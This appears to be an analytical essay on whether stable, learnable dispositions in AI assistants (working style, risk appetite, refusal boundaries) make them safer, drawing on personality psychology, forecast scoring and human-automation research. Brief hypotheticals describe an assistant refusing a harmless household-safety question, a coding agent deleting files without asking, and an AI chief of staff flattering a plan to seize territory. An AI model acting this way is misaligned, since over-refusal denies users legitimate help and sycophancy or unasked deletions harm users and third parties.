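# Stable, learnable dispositions as a safety property of AI assistants

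## What a disposition is and how an AI assistant comes to have one

An AI assistant is a program that answers requests in ordinary language and, increasingly, carries out whole tasks such as writing software or booking travel. It is built on a large language model, a neural network that has learned from a vast body of text to predict how a text continues. Two assistants of about equal ability can behave differently. *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (Zhao, Gao and colleagues, 2026) starts from users' reports that AI agents (assistants that act through tools over many steps) differ in initiative, caution, wordiness and readiness to push back. If such tendencies were stable, people could learn them as they learn a colleague's habits, and would know better when to rely on an assistant and when to check its work. Whether that would make assistants safer is an open question, and answering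 it first requires a clear idea of what a tendency is.

### A property that may never show itself

Philosophers call a tendency to behave in a certain way under certain conditions a *disposition*. Their stock example is the fragility of glass. A glass is fragile if it would shatter when struck, even if it stands in a cupboard for fifty years without a crack. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) notes that a thing can have a disposition without ever displaying it. In the entry's simplest definition, an object has the disposition to do M in conditions C exactly when it would do M if C held. So an assistant can have a disposition to ask before deleting files even in a week when no deletion comes up.

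A glass in thick packing is a problem for the simple definition because it does not break when struck, yet most people would still call it fragile. A dead wire poses a different problem if a device next to it makes it live whenever a conductor is about to touch it. The wire would conduct if touched, but as it lies there it has no such disposition. Both problems also arise with assistants. A company may run a separate filter that deletes dangerous answers before the user sees them, while the model still tends to write them. Or its software may switch to a stricter model whenever a medical question arrives, so nobody sees how the usual model handles one.

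Philosophers disagree about whether a glass in protective packing is still disposed to break when struck. Some hold that it is only disposed to break when struck without the packing. Others tie dispositions to the object's own make-up, so they consider the glass as fragile as ever. For AI assistants, this dispute becomes a practical choice about what to measure. A user uses the model with its filter and everything else around it, so the whole system's tendencies are the ones worth learning. A developer who licenses the bare model to other firms needs to know how the model behaves on its own.

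Dispositions are easy to confuse with single acts and with capabilities. A single act may be untypical of the model. A capability is what a model can do when someone tries to get it to. Philosophers list "capability" among the near-synonyms of "disposition", but in discussions of AI systems the two words mean different things. For example, a model that can write an excellent plan may still start running commands immediately if no one asks it for a plan.

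A value is something that counts in favour of an action, such as truthfulness or care for others. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii et al., 2026) uses a test in which an AI discovers fabricated results in the trial of a life-saving drug. Reporting them would be truthful, but hiding them would keep the drug available to patients. An assistant might give weight to both values, and what it tends to do when they conflict is a disposition. Some dispositions don't reflect any value, such as a habit of picking whichever option comes first.

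A persona is broader still and includes many dispositions. Minder and colleagues define it as the traits, values and style of a speaker that persist from one document to another. Someone who writes formally at work and casually to friends has one persona, because the way they adapt to the situation persists. But if an agent always stops after fifty steps because its software cuts it off, that tendency is not part of a persona.

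### Where the tendencies come from

An assistant acquires its habits in stages of training, not from written rules that a program follows. In *pre-training*, developers train the model to predict what comes next at each point in books, news articles, code and forum conversations. Doing this well takes more than grammar, because how a forum thread continues depends on who is writing and what they want. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives an example from the base model of Claude Sonnet 4.5, meaning the model after pre-training and before any further training. That model completed a story in which Linda asks David for a reference for a job he secretly wants himself, and he gives her a lukewarm one. To continue such a story, a model has to represent what each character believes and wants. The model therefore has many contradictory tendencies from the start, and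 the same network can continue a text in the manner of a cautious accountant or a reckless one.

Developers can get a rough assistant out of a base model without more training by formatting the input as a dialogue and letting the model fill in the assistant's side. One early method placed fourteen sample conversations with a helpful assistant before the user's question. The samples made a helpful reply the most probable continuation without changing the model's weights.

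*Post-training* changes the network itself. Developers feed it dialogues and adjust its parameters so that helpful, accurate and thoughtful replies become more probable and harmful or inaccurate ones less so. Persona training, which gives the model a chosen character, usually happens at this stage too. Marks and colleagues think the traits of the resulting character, which they call the Assistant, largely explain how the product behaves, though they are unsure how complete that explanation is. The term "disposition" applies either way, because the model is more likely to give some replies than others, whatever the cause.

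Lewis (1997), in *Finkish Dispositions*, notes that dispositions can come and go, and that people can cause these changes, as when glass-blowers anneal a new joint to make it less fragile. Post-training similarly changes an AI assistant's dispositions, though Minder and colleagues cite several studies in which further training eroded the behaviour that earlier training had put in place.

The parameters stay fixed after training, but the input keeps changing, and much of it does not come from the user. The company that offers the assistant usually puts a *system prompt* before the conversation, a set of standing instructions such as "answer only questions about our products". An agent also has a *harness*, the software that gives the model tools, instructions and memory so that it can act. A model may well plan more if its harness shows it a to-do list at every step, and an observer could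 easily credit the extra planning to the model rather than the harness.

Zhao and colleagues had to separate these influences, because their records of agents at work came from 50 harnesses and 80 models. For each feature of behaviour, such as how often an agent plans, they fitted an equation of the form

feature = overall average + task effect + harness effect + model effect + remainder

and then subtracted the task and harness effects. They threw out any harness that had only ever run one model. The method assumes that a harness shifts every model by the same amount. If some harness makes one model bolder and another more timid, the equation has no place for that except the remainder.

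### Why the behaviour is a distribution

The last ingredient is chance. At each step a language model produces a score for every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary. Software converts the scores into probabilities, draws one token at random in accordance with them, adds it to the text and runs the model again. A setting called the *temperature* controls how far the draw favours the front-runners. If token i has score zᵢ and the temperature is T, then

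p(i) = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T).

Suppose a reply to a request can open with only two tokens, "Sure" and "Sorry", and "Sure" scores one point higher. The reply opens with "Sure" 73% of the time at temperature 1, 88% at 0.5, and 62% at 2. As the temperature approaches zero, it almost always opens with "Sure". The opening matters because the rest of the reply continues from it, and a reply that begins with "Sorry" seldom goes on to provide help.

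A low temperature can make a model give the same answer consistently even when another answer scores almost as high. It does not strengthen the underlying tendency, so a small change in wording that reverses the order of the scores can also reverse the answer.

The probability of a whole reply y to an input x is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each one conditional on the input and on the tokens already drawn:

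P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) · P(y₂ | x, y₁) · P(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) · …

Here x is the model's full input, which consists of the system prompt, the material from the harness and the conversation so far. The probability that the assistant refuses x is the sum of P(y | x) over all replies y that count as refusals. Strictly speaking, the model's behaviour on a given input is a probability distribution over replies, and a disposition describes where the probability lies across a whole class of inputs.

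Anecdotes are weaker evidence of an assistant's disposition than they seem, because the same disposition can leave people with different impressions. Suppose an assistant refuses a certain request 20% of the time. Someone who tries it once will probably get help and conclude that the assistant helps. Someone who tries it five times has a 67% chance of at least one refusal and may conclude that the assistant is erratic. Someone who tries it ten times has about a one in nine chance of getting help every time.

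### Three tendencies

*Working style* is the way an assistant goes about a task. For example, when a user asks for help sorting a folder of holiday photographs, one assistant describes nearly every step before taking it, while another plans once at the start, or not at all, and then runs a long batch of commands.

An assistant's *risk appetite* shows in how it chooses between options that differ in uncertainty. For a trip to a wedding, one assistant books cheap flights with a forty-minute connection, while another pays more for a direct flight.

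The *refusal boundary* is the line between requests an assistant helps with and requests it turns down. For example, if a parent asks which household cleaners give off poisonous gas when mixed, one assistant might list them with a warning, while another might decline because the question mentions poisonous gas.

Some of these tendencies show more often than others. Users see an assistant's working style in almost every task, but someone who asks only for recipes and spreadsheet formulas may never come near the refusal boundary and so will learn little about it. In the same way, the owner of a glass that has never been knocked doesn't know how hard a knock it can take.

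### What personality psychology has to offer

Psychologists spent much of the twentieth century arguing about whether people have such tendencies, and in the process they developed most of the tools that researchers now apply to AI models. The sharpest challenge came from Walter Mischel's book *Personality and Assessment* (1968). *Persons, behaviors and situations* (Funder, 2009) quotes the passage in which Mischel coined the term "personality coefficient" for the correlation of .20 to .30 that researchers repeatedly found between trait scores from questionnaires and behaviour measured in some other way. The square of a correlation is the share of variation in one measure that the other accounts for, so even a correlation of .30 leaves 91% of the variation unexplained. A high conscientiousness score, for example, is only a weak predictor of whether someone will hand in a particular report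 on time.

Funder notes that later work raised the ceiling on correlations between traits and behavior to about .40, and that correlations in this range still allow correct either-or predictions 65 to 70% of the time. He also notes that the famous experiments on the power of situations found effects of about the same size. Mischel later said his conclusion was that researchers had been "looking in the wrong places".

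Seymour Epstein's reply of 1979, in a paper subtitled "On Predicting Most of the People Much of the Time", was that single acts are the wrong thing to predict. A person is a bit more assertive than usual on one occasion and a bit less on another, and over many occasions, as W. W. Norton's *The Person-Situation Debate*, a textbook chapter, explains, the ups and downs tend to cancel. The gain is easy to work out from a formula that Spearman and Brown published in 1910. If behaviour in any two situations correlates at r, then two averages, each over k situations, correlate at

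kr / (1 + (k − 1)r).

With r = .25, averages over ten situations correlate at .77, and averages over thirty at .91.

Epstein's point is sound, but the same arithmetic shows its limit. However many past acts go into the average, its correlation with the *next single act* cannot exceed the square root of r, which here is .5. The average is therefore more useful to a company that wants to know how often its assistant will refuse over a million conversations than to a person about to hand over one task.

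By the 1980s, many psychologists had given up the extreme view that situations explain conduct and traits do not, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Moral Character* (2016). But they still had to explain the variation that is lost when a person's behaviour is averaged across situations. In *A Cognitive-Affective System Theory of Personality*, Mischel and Shoda (1995) argued that much of it reflects the person's personality. They compared averaging to climate statistics. It is useful to know that San Francisco is cooler and wetter than Los Angeles, but a meteorologist who knew only that would be a poor forecaster. They proposed that people have steady "if this situation, then that behaviour" patterns, and that two people with the same average can have very different patterns.

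Their evidence came from a summer camp for children aged 7 to 13, where observers watched each child for an average of 167 hours over six weeks. They recorded how the child behaved in five situations: when a peer teased them, when a peer approached them in a friendly way, and when an adult praised them, warned them or gave them time out. The researchers scored each child against the norm for each situation, to remove the effect it had on all the children. They then split the occasions into two samples and checked whether each child's profile in one matched their profile in the other. If the remaining variation were noise, the correlation between the two profiles would average zero. It averaged .47 for verbal aggression, .41 for compliance, .28 for whining and .19 for prosocial talk. Child 9, for example, was far more aggressive than others when warned by an adult and less aggressive than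 others when a peer was friendly, while Child 28 showed nearly the reverse pattern.

If-then patterns are real but not very strong. Funder cites a 2008 study in which people's average tendencies had a stability of around .80 and their if-then patterns only about .30. His statistical explanation is that a pattern is what remains after the average is subtracted, and this remainder contains a larger share of error.

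This handicap ought to matter less for an assistant. A tester can give the same model the same prompt a thousand times from the same starting point, which nobody can do with a child at camp. The tester can therefore estimate the probability of a behaviour in each situation about as closely as the budget allows. Knowing which situations to compare is harder. Mischel and Shoda asked campers and staff to describe particular children and noted the qualifications that came up, such as "when someone teases him about his glasses". They did this instead of sorting situations by place or activity, such as the dining hall or woodworking. Sorting an assistant's work into coding, medicine and law may be equivalent to sorting by place or activity. Its behaviour could depend instead on something that varies within each of those fields, such as whether a step can be undone.

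Zhao and colleagues use the older test that Epstein and Mischel argued about, asking whether differences between models on one kind of task reappear on another. A high correlation means that the models keep their order, so the one that plans most in coding also plans most in research. That helps someone choosing among models, but a person who already works with one assistant needs to know its if-then pattern. Funder warns that each refinement of such a pattern makes it more accurate but harder to keep in mind. For example, Mary is dominant at work but not at home, and at home she gives way about dinner but not about money. An assistant's pattern can likewise be perfectly stable and still have too many conditions for anyone to learn.

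## Stability, consistency and learnability told apart

If a pattern can be stable yet impossible to learn, stability and learnability need separate definitions. Consistency also needs its own, since it is easily confused with both. All three concern p(b | s), the probability of behaviour b in situation s, where b might be "asks before deleting a file" and s is the model's entire input.

### Definitions

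An assistant is *stable* if p(b | s) stays about the same when s changes only in ways that should not matter, and if repeated runs of the same s give the same behaviour. "Cancel my subscription" and "end my plan" ask for the same thing, so a customer-service agent should treat them alike. In *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) call steadiness under rewording "perturbation stability" and steadiness across reruns "sampling stability", and distinguish both from consistency. Sampling stability requires p(b | s) to be close to 0 or 1, because at values in between, the same prompt sometimes leads to b and sometimes doesn't.

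Testers have to judge which changes to a prompt should leave the answer the same, because no statistic can settle that. For example, an assistant might give the maximum dose of a drug to users who write "I'm a nurse" but refer everyone else to a pharmacist. A tester who considers the claim irrelevant, since anyone can type it, will record instability, while one who considers it relevant will record a sensible response to context.

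An assistant is *consistent* if p(b | s) stays about the same across situations that differ in substance, such as in task, domain or stakes. Testers usually compare averages, such as the shares of cautious answers to medical and coding requests. Consistency is not always desirable, because a warm assistant should not answer a grieving user the way it answers someone planning a trip.

A looser test, used by Zhao and colleagues, is whether several models keep the same order from one context to the next. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) ranked nine models on eleven traits in five deployment contexts and measured the agreement between rankings with Kendall's W, which is 1 when they match perfectly. The order hardly changed for surprise (W = .90), even though context accounted for 43% of the variance in scores, but it changed much more for joy (W = .50). Across all the traits, about a fifth of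 the variance came from differences in how individual models responded to particular contexts.

*Learnability* is how accurately a person forecasts b in new situations after seeing some of the assistant's behaviour. It therefore depends on the person and what they have seen, as well as on the assistant.

Other authors use the same words differently. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) uses "consistency" for getting the same result on reruns and "robustness" for withstanding changes such as rewording. It uses "predictability" for whether an agent's stated confidence matches its success, which doesn't involve a human forecaster.

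### Scoring a forecast

Weather forecasters faced the problem of grading probabilities long before anyone had an AI assistant. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, proposed the score that now carries his name. For yes-or-no events it is usually written

BS = (1/n) Σᵢ (fᵢ − oᵢ)²,

where fᵢ is the forecast probability and oᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better.

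Suppose Maya has used an assistant for a month and forecasts whether it will ask before acting on four new requests. She says 90%, 80%, 30% and 60%. The assistant asks on the first two and acts without asking on the others. Her squared errors are 0.01, 0.04, 0.09 and 0.36, so her Brier score is 0.125. Someone who knew nothing and said 50% every time would score 0.25. Maya's month of experience let her halve that error, and most of what remains comes from the last forecast.

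The score mixes two sources of error, which a little algebra separates. If the true probability is p and the forecast is f, the expected score is

p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f² = (f − p)² + p(1 − p).

More experience with the assistant can reduce (f − p)², the forecaster's error in estimating p, but not p(1 − p), which comes from randomness in the assistant itself. Rabanser and colleagues measure whether an agent gets the same result on reruns with (2p − 1)², which equals 1 − 4p(1 − p) and is therefore the randomness term on a different scale.

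The minimum size of the ignorance term depends on who is forecasting. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) defines a system's unpredictability as the lowest expected error that any predictor can reach within a given budget of data, memory and computation. Its example is six imaginary self-driving cars, all with the same average performance of 62.5%. One car's failures depend on how winding the road is, another's on fog, and those of two more on both. The failures of the last two follow no pattern that a simple formula in those two variables can capture. For learnability, the predictor is a person with ordinary memory and patience, who may do much worse than the best formula.

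Forecasts of a system's behaviour can score well even when the system performs badly. *PredictaBoard* (Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues, 2025) points out that a model that always fails is perfectly predictable.

### Four imagined assistants

Let b be "gives the cautious answer", and suppose that half of all requests are medical and half are brainstorming.

The *uniform* assistant is always cautious. Anyone who has watched it in both kinds of work will forecast caution with 100% probability and score 0. It is also tiresome to use, because it hedges as much when listing party themes as when giving a drug dose.

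The *two-rule* assistant is cautious in medicine and bold in brainstorming. It is stable but about as inconsistent as an assistant can be. A user who knows only its overall rate forecasts 50% and scores 0.25, while a user who knows the rule scores 0. In practice the rule would sometimes be unclear, because a request to brainstorm possible causes of a rash is both medicine and brainstorming.

The *coin-flipping* assistant gives the cautious answer 70% of the time, whatever the request. It is perfectly consistent, and rewording a request doesn't change the odds, but running the same request again can produce a different answer. A user who knows the rate can predict the answers with a score no better than 0.21, which *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* calculates for a biased coin. The remaining error is all due to chance, so the user has nothing left to learn. Over a thousand requests, the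 number of cautious answers will almost always fall between about 670 and 730, but a user who counts on a cautious answer to a single request has a 30% chance of being wrong.

The *digit-sum* assistant adds up the digits of the numbers in a request and is cautious if the total is even. It gives the cautious answer about 40 milligrams and the bold one about 50. Its answer stays the same when the request is rerun, or reworded with the same figures. (If it counted letters instead, one extra letter would flip the answer, so it would also be unstable.) If even and odd totals are equally common, it is cautious half the time in both medicine and brainstorming. Although the assistant is deterministic, a user who doesn't work out the rule forecasts 50% and scores 0.25, which is worse than the score for the coin-flipper.

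| Assistant | Same on reruns? | Same odds when reworded? | Same average in both domains? | Brier score of an experienced user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | yes | yes | yes | 0 |
| Two-rule | yes | yes | no | 0 |
| Coin-flipping | no | yes | yes | 0.21 |
| Digit-sum | yes | yes | yes | 0.25 |

The uniform and digit-sum assistants pass the same three tests, but the first is trivial to predict and the second is almost impossible to predict. A tester who measures only stability and domain averages could not warn users about this difference.

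An assistant can also be learnable without being stable, a case the table leaves open. If an assistant turns bold whenever a request contains the word "please", it is unstable, because the word should not matter, but a user could learn the pattern in an afternoon. So none of the three properties guarantees either of the others, unless consistency is defined very strictly. If it requires p(b | s) to be the same in every situation, as it is for the coin-flipper, then a consistent assistant is also stable under rewording, and a user needs to learn only one number. Tests of consistency rarely check for anything so strict. They compare averages, and the digit-sum assistant can pass that comparison.

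Real systems also improve on one property without improving on another. Rabanser and colleagues ran 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two sets of agent tasks, five times per task. In recent models, the agents' confidence matched their success noticeably better, but agreement between reruns improved little, and smaller models often equalled or beat larger ones on it. Reruns differed even at temperature zero, where rounding and server load can still change a model's choices. Most agents handled failing tools well, but models varied a lot in how sensitive they were to rephrased instructions. These results measure success at tasks rather than tendencies such as caution, so they are indirect evidence about dispositions.

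Something like the digit-sum assistant could arise by accident, though nobody would build it on purpose. Pacchiardi and colleagues trained simple statistical predictors to forecast whether each of 41 language models would answer a question correctly, using only the question's text. Most did about as well as guessing. That may have more to do with weak predictors than with a lack of pattern in the models, and failing to find a pattern seldom shows which is the cause. Cryptographers deliberately build an extreme case, fully deterministic functions whose output no feasible computation can distinguish from random without a secret key. If an assistant chose this way, someone without the key could watch it for a lifetime and be no better at predicting its choices.

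### What "characterizable" should mean

Users need a description of an assistant that they can remember and rely on in new cases. An assistant is *characterizable* if a short description predicts its behaviour well. The description may contain conditions, so the two-rule assistant is as characterizable as the uniform one. The coin-flipper has the shortest description, a single number, but that number predicts only its average behaviour.

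The digit-sum assistant is a problem for this definition because its rule, "cautious if the digits add up to an even number", is short. A user who was told this rule could use pencil and paper to predict the assistant's behavior perfectly. But few people would discover it by watching the assistant, and fewer would add up the digits before every request. The definition therefore has to count a rule as short only if it uses terms that users notice and can apply at a glance, such as the subject of a request or whether a step can be undone.

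Experiments support the idea that a rule's length affects how easily people learn it. Feldman (2000), in *Minimization of Boolean complexity in human concept learning*, showed people drawings of imaginary amoebas that differed in features such as the number, size and shading of their nuclei. People had up to twenty seconds to study which amoebas belonged to a species, and then sorted them from memory. Feldman tested 41 types of rule and measured each by the number of terms in its shortest formula using "and", "or" and "not". People made more mistakes on rules with longer formulas. A rule about one feature has length 1. An odd-or-even rule, under which an amoeba belongs if an even number of its features are present, has length 4 for two features and 10 for three. The three-feature version is the longest of the six classic three-feature types and the hardest to learn. Fass and Feldman (2002),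 in *Categorization Under Complexity*, found that description length also affects how well people learn more irregular categories.

Length and whether the smaller or the larger group was labelled "examples" together explained only about half the variation in Feldman's results. Studying some amoebas for twenty seconds is also not much like using an assistant for a year. Still, the result gives a reason to doubt that people will learn a long list of exceptions merely because each one is reliable.

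A longer description can be worth having if it removes enough error. Suppose the two-rule assistant is bold about animal medicine, and such questions make up 5% of all requests. A user who relies on the short rule will confidently mispredict the assistant's behavior on those questions and score 0.05. Adding a clause about animal medicine brings the score to 0. The exception is worth learning for a vet, but a party planner can ignore it because they would rarely ask about animal medicine.

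### Two characters on one model

Brennan and Cheong (2026), in *Behavioral Assurance for Socially Deployed AI Agents*, believe they saw conditional patterns of this sort when they closely compared two AI characters, a sceptic who uses humour to resist exploitation and a warm, earnest character. These were among seventeen characters they built on the same model, with the same tools, memory and interface. Only the written descriptions differed, so the characters came from prompting rather than persona training.

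Both characters answered a question about giving honest feedback on a friend's weak novel and another about a coworker who keeps taking credit for the user's work. Their voices were clearly different, but their advice largely matched. For example, both recommended starting with the novel's strengths and having a calm, direct talk with the coworker. Of the fourteen pieces of advice that Brennan and Cheong list, eight came from both characters, four only from the sceptic and two only from the earnest one. The sceptic's additional advice was strategic, telling the user to escalate to a hard conversation if the stakes were high, to distinguish a careless coworker from a malicious one, to document the evidence first, and then to take it to a manager.

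Brennan and Cheong liken these additions to the steady if-then patterns that Mischel and Shoda found in people, but the comparison is shaky. "If the coworker is malicious, document it" tells the user what to do in a given situation. An if-then pattern in Mischel and Shoda's sense would describe how the character itself behaves in a given situation, such as growing more guarded when a conversation turns to money. Adding contingencies to both answers looks more like a uniform habit. A better candidate is the sceptic's offer to step out of character if the user's problem was real, because it makes the sceptic's own conduct depend on the situation.

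The comparison rests on four replies. Each character answered each question only once, so we can't tell a lasting difference from chance. If the model includes some piece of advice half the time, two runs of the same character will differ on it half the time. The questions were also asked in one continuous conversation, and the characters increasingly remarked that they were being tested; the sceptic mentioned a "lightning round". Brennan and Cheong call the observations illustrative and describe later runs with fresh sessions and repeats. The case does show how easily a difference in voice can be mistaken for a difference in behaviour, so a tester has to decide whether b stands for the tone or the recommendation.

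### Steadiness over time

So far p(b | s) has left out time, but a user learns how an assistant behaves over weeks and needs what they learned to stay true. Behaviour can shift within a long conversation, between sessions and between versions of the model. *LLM-Based Educational Simulation* (2026) notes that steadiness within conversations and steadiness between them can fail separately. A simulated student might behave differently each time it starts up yet stay steady within each conversation, or start the same way every time and then drift.

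Within a conversation the model stays the same, but its input grows, because everything said so far is part of s. If the model's behaviour drifts as the conversation goes on, and the earlier talk should have no bearing on the present request, that is a failure of stability. *Stable Personas* (Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues, 2026) tested for such drift by instructing seven models to play people with high, moderate or low levels of ADHD symptoms. Each character came out much the same across fresh conversations. Three of the seven models also served as raters, and their ratings of the high-symptom character had a standard deviation of 2.7 points on a 36-point scale. The models then talked for 18 turns with a partner who asked simple questions and offered no opinions. Between turns 6 and 18 the ratings fell by 3.5 points for the high-symptom characters and 2.4 for the moderate ones,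 although the models' own questionnaire answers barely changed. In the high-symptom role, the fall ranged from 1.6 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 5.5 for GPT-5.1. The raters agreed less as the conversations grew longer, so the exact sizes are uncertain. These roles were also assigned in a prompt, and a character that comes from training may hold up better or worse.

A commercial model can change between sessions while keeping the same name. *Predicting the scale limits of social mechanisms in agent societies* (2026) reports simulations in which AI agents decide whether to give to a partner. When the agents knew nothing about the partner, the share that gave rose from roughly 0.6 to 0.93 within days, although the model name had not changed. Several effects kept their direction. For example, a report about the current partner still reduced giving, and a report about a third party still made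 no difference. But one snapshot of the model responded strongly to evidence stated in percentages, and another did not. A user's sense that an assistant is *more* careful in one situation than another may therefore stay accurate for longer than their sense of how careful it is, though not always.

The same shift shows why the raw Brier score, where lower is better, can mislead. A user who had learned the old rate and forecast 60% would have scored 0.24 before the change. With the same forecast after the change, their score would improve to about 0.17 even though the forecast is now outdated, because behaviour at 93% is much less random. An up-to-date user would score 0.065, and the difference between 0.17 and 0.065 is the ignorance term.

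A new version changes p(b | s) itself, so what users learned about the old one may no longer hold. The software around a model can have the same effect. When Brennan and Cheong moved a research assistant with six specified characters to a new development environment, three new characters, apparently written by an AI coding assistant, replaced three of the original six before any user had typed a question.

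## The argument that learnable dispositions make an assistant safer

When an assistant's characters change overnight, what its user had learned about the old ones no longer applies. It is less obvious that the change also makes the user less safe. The argument that it does has three premises.

1. People decide what to hand to an assistant, and how closely to check its work, by what they expect it to do.
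2. Wrong expectations cause harm. Someone who trusts an assistant too much lets its mistakes through, and someone who trusts it too little wastes effort on checks or goes without its help.
3. Experience corrects wrong expectations only if the assistant behaves steadily enough for its past conduct to be a guide to its future conduct.
4. So, other things equal, an assistant with learnable dispositions does less harm.

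The conclusion is about learnability because steadiness alone would not be enough, as the digit-sum assistant shows. Experiments would have to show how well people actually learn to predict real models. "Other things equal" means that the two assistants being compared make the same mistakes equally often and differ only in how well people can foresee them.

### A coding agent that usually asks

Suppose a developer uses a coding agent for clean-up jobs that each involve deleting files. In 95 jobs out of 100, the agent asks first, and the developer catches any error. In the other five, it deletes without asking. One in ten of those deletions destroys something that takes ten hours to rebuild, so the average loss is an hour of work per deletion. The developer can prevent the loss by making a backup before the job, which takes five minutes.

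If the five exceptions fall at random, a developer who never makes backups loses five hours per hundred jobs. Backing up every time would take more than eight hours, so the best policy is to accept the losses.

Now suppose the agent always asks except in folders with "temp" in their name, and that five jobs in a hundred involve such a folder. A developer who knows this backs up before those five jobs and loses nothing. The backups take 25 minutes in total, compared with the five hours lost before, even though the agent skips the question just as often.

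A developer who doesn't know the pattern can make too few backups or too many. After twenty jobs there is a 36% chance that no exception has come up, and a developer who then concludes that the agent always asks will make no backups and lose the five hours. One who lost a folder in the first week may back up everything from then on and spend the eight hours doing so.

The same reasoning works for any check. Let c be the cost of checking, L the average loss from an unchecked exception, and q the probability of an exception. A sensible user checks when qL is greater than c and so pays the smaller of the two, min(c, qL). If q varies between situations, a user who knows only its average q̄ pays min(c, q̄L), while a user who knows q for each situation s pays on average

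Σₛ P(s) · min(c, qₛL).

This is at most min(c, q̄L), because the better-informed user could ignore what they know and treat every job alike. But the formula counts only the user's own losses and assumes that the user can do something about a bad forecast.

### Where the argument comes from

Researchers who study how people work with machines made a large part of this argument two decades ago. *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a Team Player in Joint Human-Agent Activity* (Klein, Woods, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2004) lists what people need to act together. They must agree to work together, be able to predict and redirect one another, and maintain common ground, meaning the knowledge and assumptions they share. When tasks depend on each other, nobody can plan their own part without an accurate idea of what the others will do. Skilled teams get that idea from long experience together. Bureaucracies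 with high staff turnover lack that experience, so they rely on explicit procedures.

In one of their examples, highly automated flight systems left airline pilots wondering what the automation was doing, why, and what it would do next. In another, from an army exercise, a brigade commander couldn't tell whether a staff member had seen a change on the shared display, so he called to make sure. These observations illustrate the problems unpredictability can cause, but they didn't come from experiments and don't measure how much harm a more predictable machine would prevent.

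One of the aviation cases suggests that steady behaviour alone is not enough. When ice on a wing makes the lift uneven, the automation can compensate without the crew noticing. The aircraft flies normally and predictably until the automation nears the limit of what it can correct, and the crew may then take over too late or unprepared. Klein and colleagues therefore also want machines to make their status and intentions obvious. Christoffersen and Woods (2002), in *How to make automated systems team players*, had already argued that designers should ensure from the beginning that people can see what the machine is doing and will do next, and can redirect it.

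A more recent paper comes from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. In *The importance of AI character*, MacAskill and Davidson (2026) define character as "a set of stable behavioural dispositions" that shapes, among other things, how an agent handles ethically significant situations. They count the system prompt and any filters as part of the AI, and they hold that a system that rigidly follows fixed rules also has a character. They include stability in their definition but do not argue that it makes a character safe.

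Forethought's *AI character is a big deal* comes closer to the present argument in an appendix to its web version. In its scenario, a head of state gives an order of doubtful legality while AI systems are working in military logistics, law enforcement and communications. In one version, nobody knows what the systems will do, and the uncertainty is destabilising. In the other, the rival factions know what the AI will do and agreed to its principles before the crisis. Not knowing how an AI will behave can therefore harm even people who have delegated nothing to it.

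Critics of the essay object that its definition is so broad that "goals" or "values" would do just as well. This seems wrong, because a goal implies steering towards some outcome, and a habit such as asking before deleting files need not do that. Their second objection, which matters more for learnability, is that the word "character" assumes an AI's tendencies are related the way human traits are. If asking about files and asking about payments are unrelated habits, a user who watches one learns nothing about the other, and only measurement can show whether they are related.

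The objection MacAskill and Davidson take most seriously is that competition and users' instructions will leave developers little say over character. Users can change the system prompt, divide up a task, or train the model further. MacAskill and Davidson reply that companies with very different cultures succeed, and that market pressure will not directly shape conduct in rare events such as a constitutional crisis. This is a fair defence of the claim that developers have a choice. Customisation is still a problem for users, because a habit they learn to expect from a model in one company's product may not hold in another's.

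### What the EU AI Act requires

European law looks like a third source of support. Tosato, Helbling and colleagues (2025) write in *Persistent Instability in LLM’s Personality Measurements* that the EU's AI Act identifies consistent performance as essential for high-risk uses. In that light, they present models' shifting answers to personality questionnaires as a safety problem.

According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, the EU Artificial Intelligence Act requires high-risk systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and to "perform consistently in those respects throughout their lifecycle". This consistency requirement covers only those three properties. A program that ranks job applicants could ask recruiters far more questions in June than in May and still comply, as long as its accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity stayed consistent.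 *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) points out that the Act doesn't define "consistent" performance, and that low variance over time is one possible reading.

Other paragraphs of the article are more relevant to the argument. High-risk systems must be as resilient as possible to "errors, faults or inconsistencies", which would cover some failures of stability. Providers must also declare accuracy levels in the instructions for use, which gives users a basis for their expectations before they have used the system. These requirements do not apply yet. An unofficial edition of *Article 15* gives the starting dates as 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III and 2 August 2028 for those under Annex I.

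### Premise 1: people delegate by what they expect

People also hand work to an assistant because a deadline is close or because their employer tells them to. A clerk who must draft every customer letter with an assistant may know its habits well but have no say in whether to use it. The clerk can usually still decide how carefully to read each draft, so the knowledge has some use. Where people can neither choose the task nor check the result, the premise is false and the argument does not apply.

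Expectations can also come from sources other than experience. Klein and colleagues thought in 2004 that people readily hand tasks to simple, transparent machines and are usually reluctant to trust complex agents. Many people now give whole tasks to agents far more complex than any that existed then, perhaps because a fluent answer or a well-known brand reassures them. These people still act on what they expect, as the argument assumes, but what they learn from using an assistant may have to overcome their first impression of it.

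### Premise 2: wrong expectations cause harm

Wrong expectations do cause harm, but an assistant can also cause harm when users predict its behavior correctly, because a stable disposition may be a bad one. In another of Forethought's scenarios, a head of state who wants to seize part of an allied country asks her AI chief of staff for a plan. The AI praises the idea and gets to work. If it always does this and she knows it, her expectations are accurate and she delegates accordingly, but the allied country is harmed by a decision it had no part in.

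The usual reply is that a consistent fault is easier to find and repair. If an assistant flatters everyone who proposes a reckless plan, a tester who sees it once can reproduce it and later confirm that a repair has worked. An assistant that flatters only one time in twenty can easily get through twenty test runs without doing so. This advantage is real, but it helps only if somebody looks for the fault and wants it fixed, and users may enjoy flattery. MacAskill and Davidson list sycophantic AIs among the things that competition might encourage.

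People with bad intentions can also use correct expectations. A contractor who wants to destroy evidence and has noticed that the coding agent never asks about folders named "temp" can move the files there first. The formula for the developer's savings would wrongly count the contractor's success as a gain.

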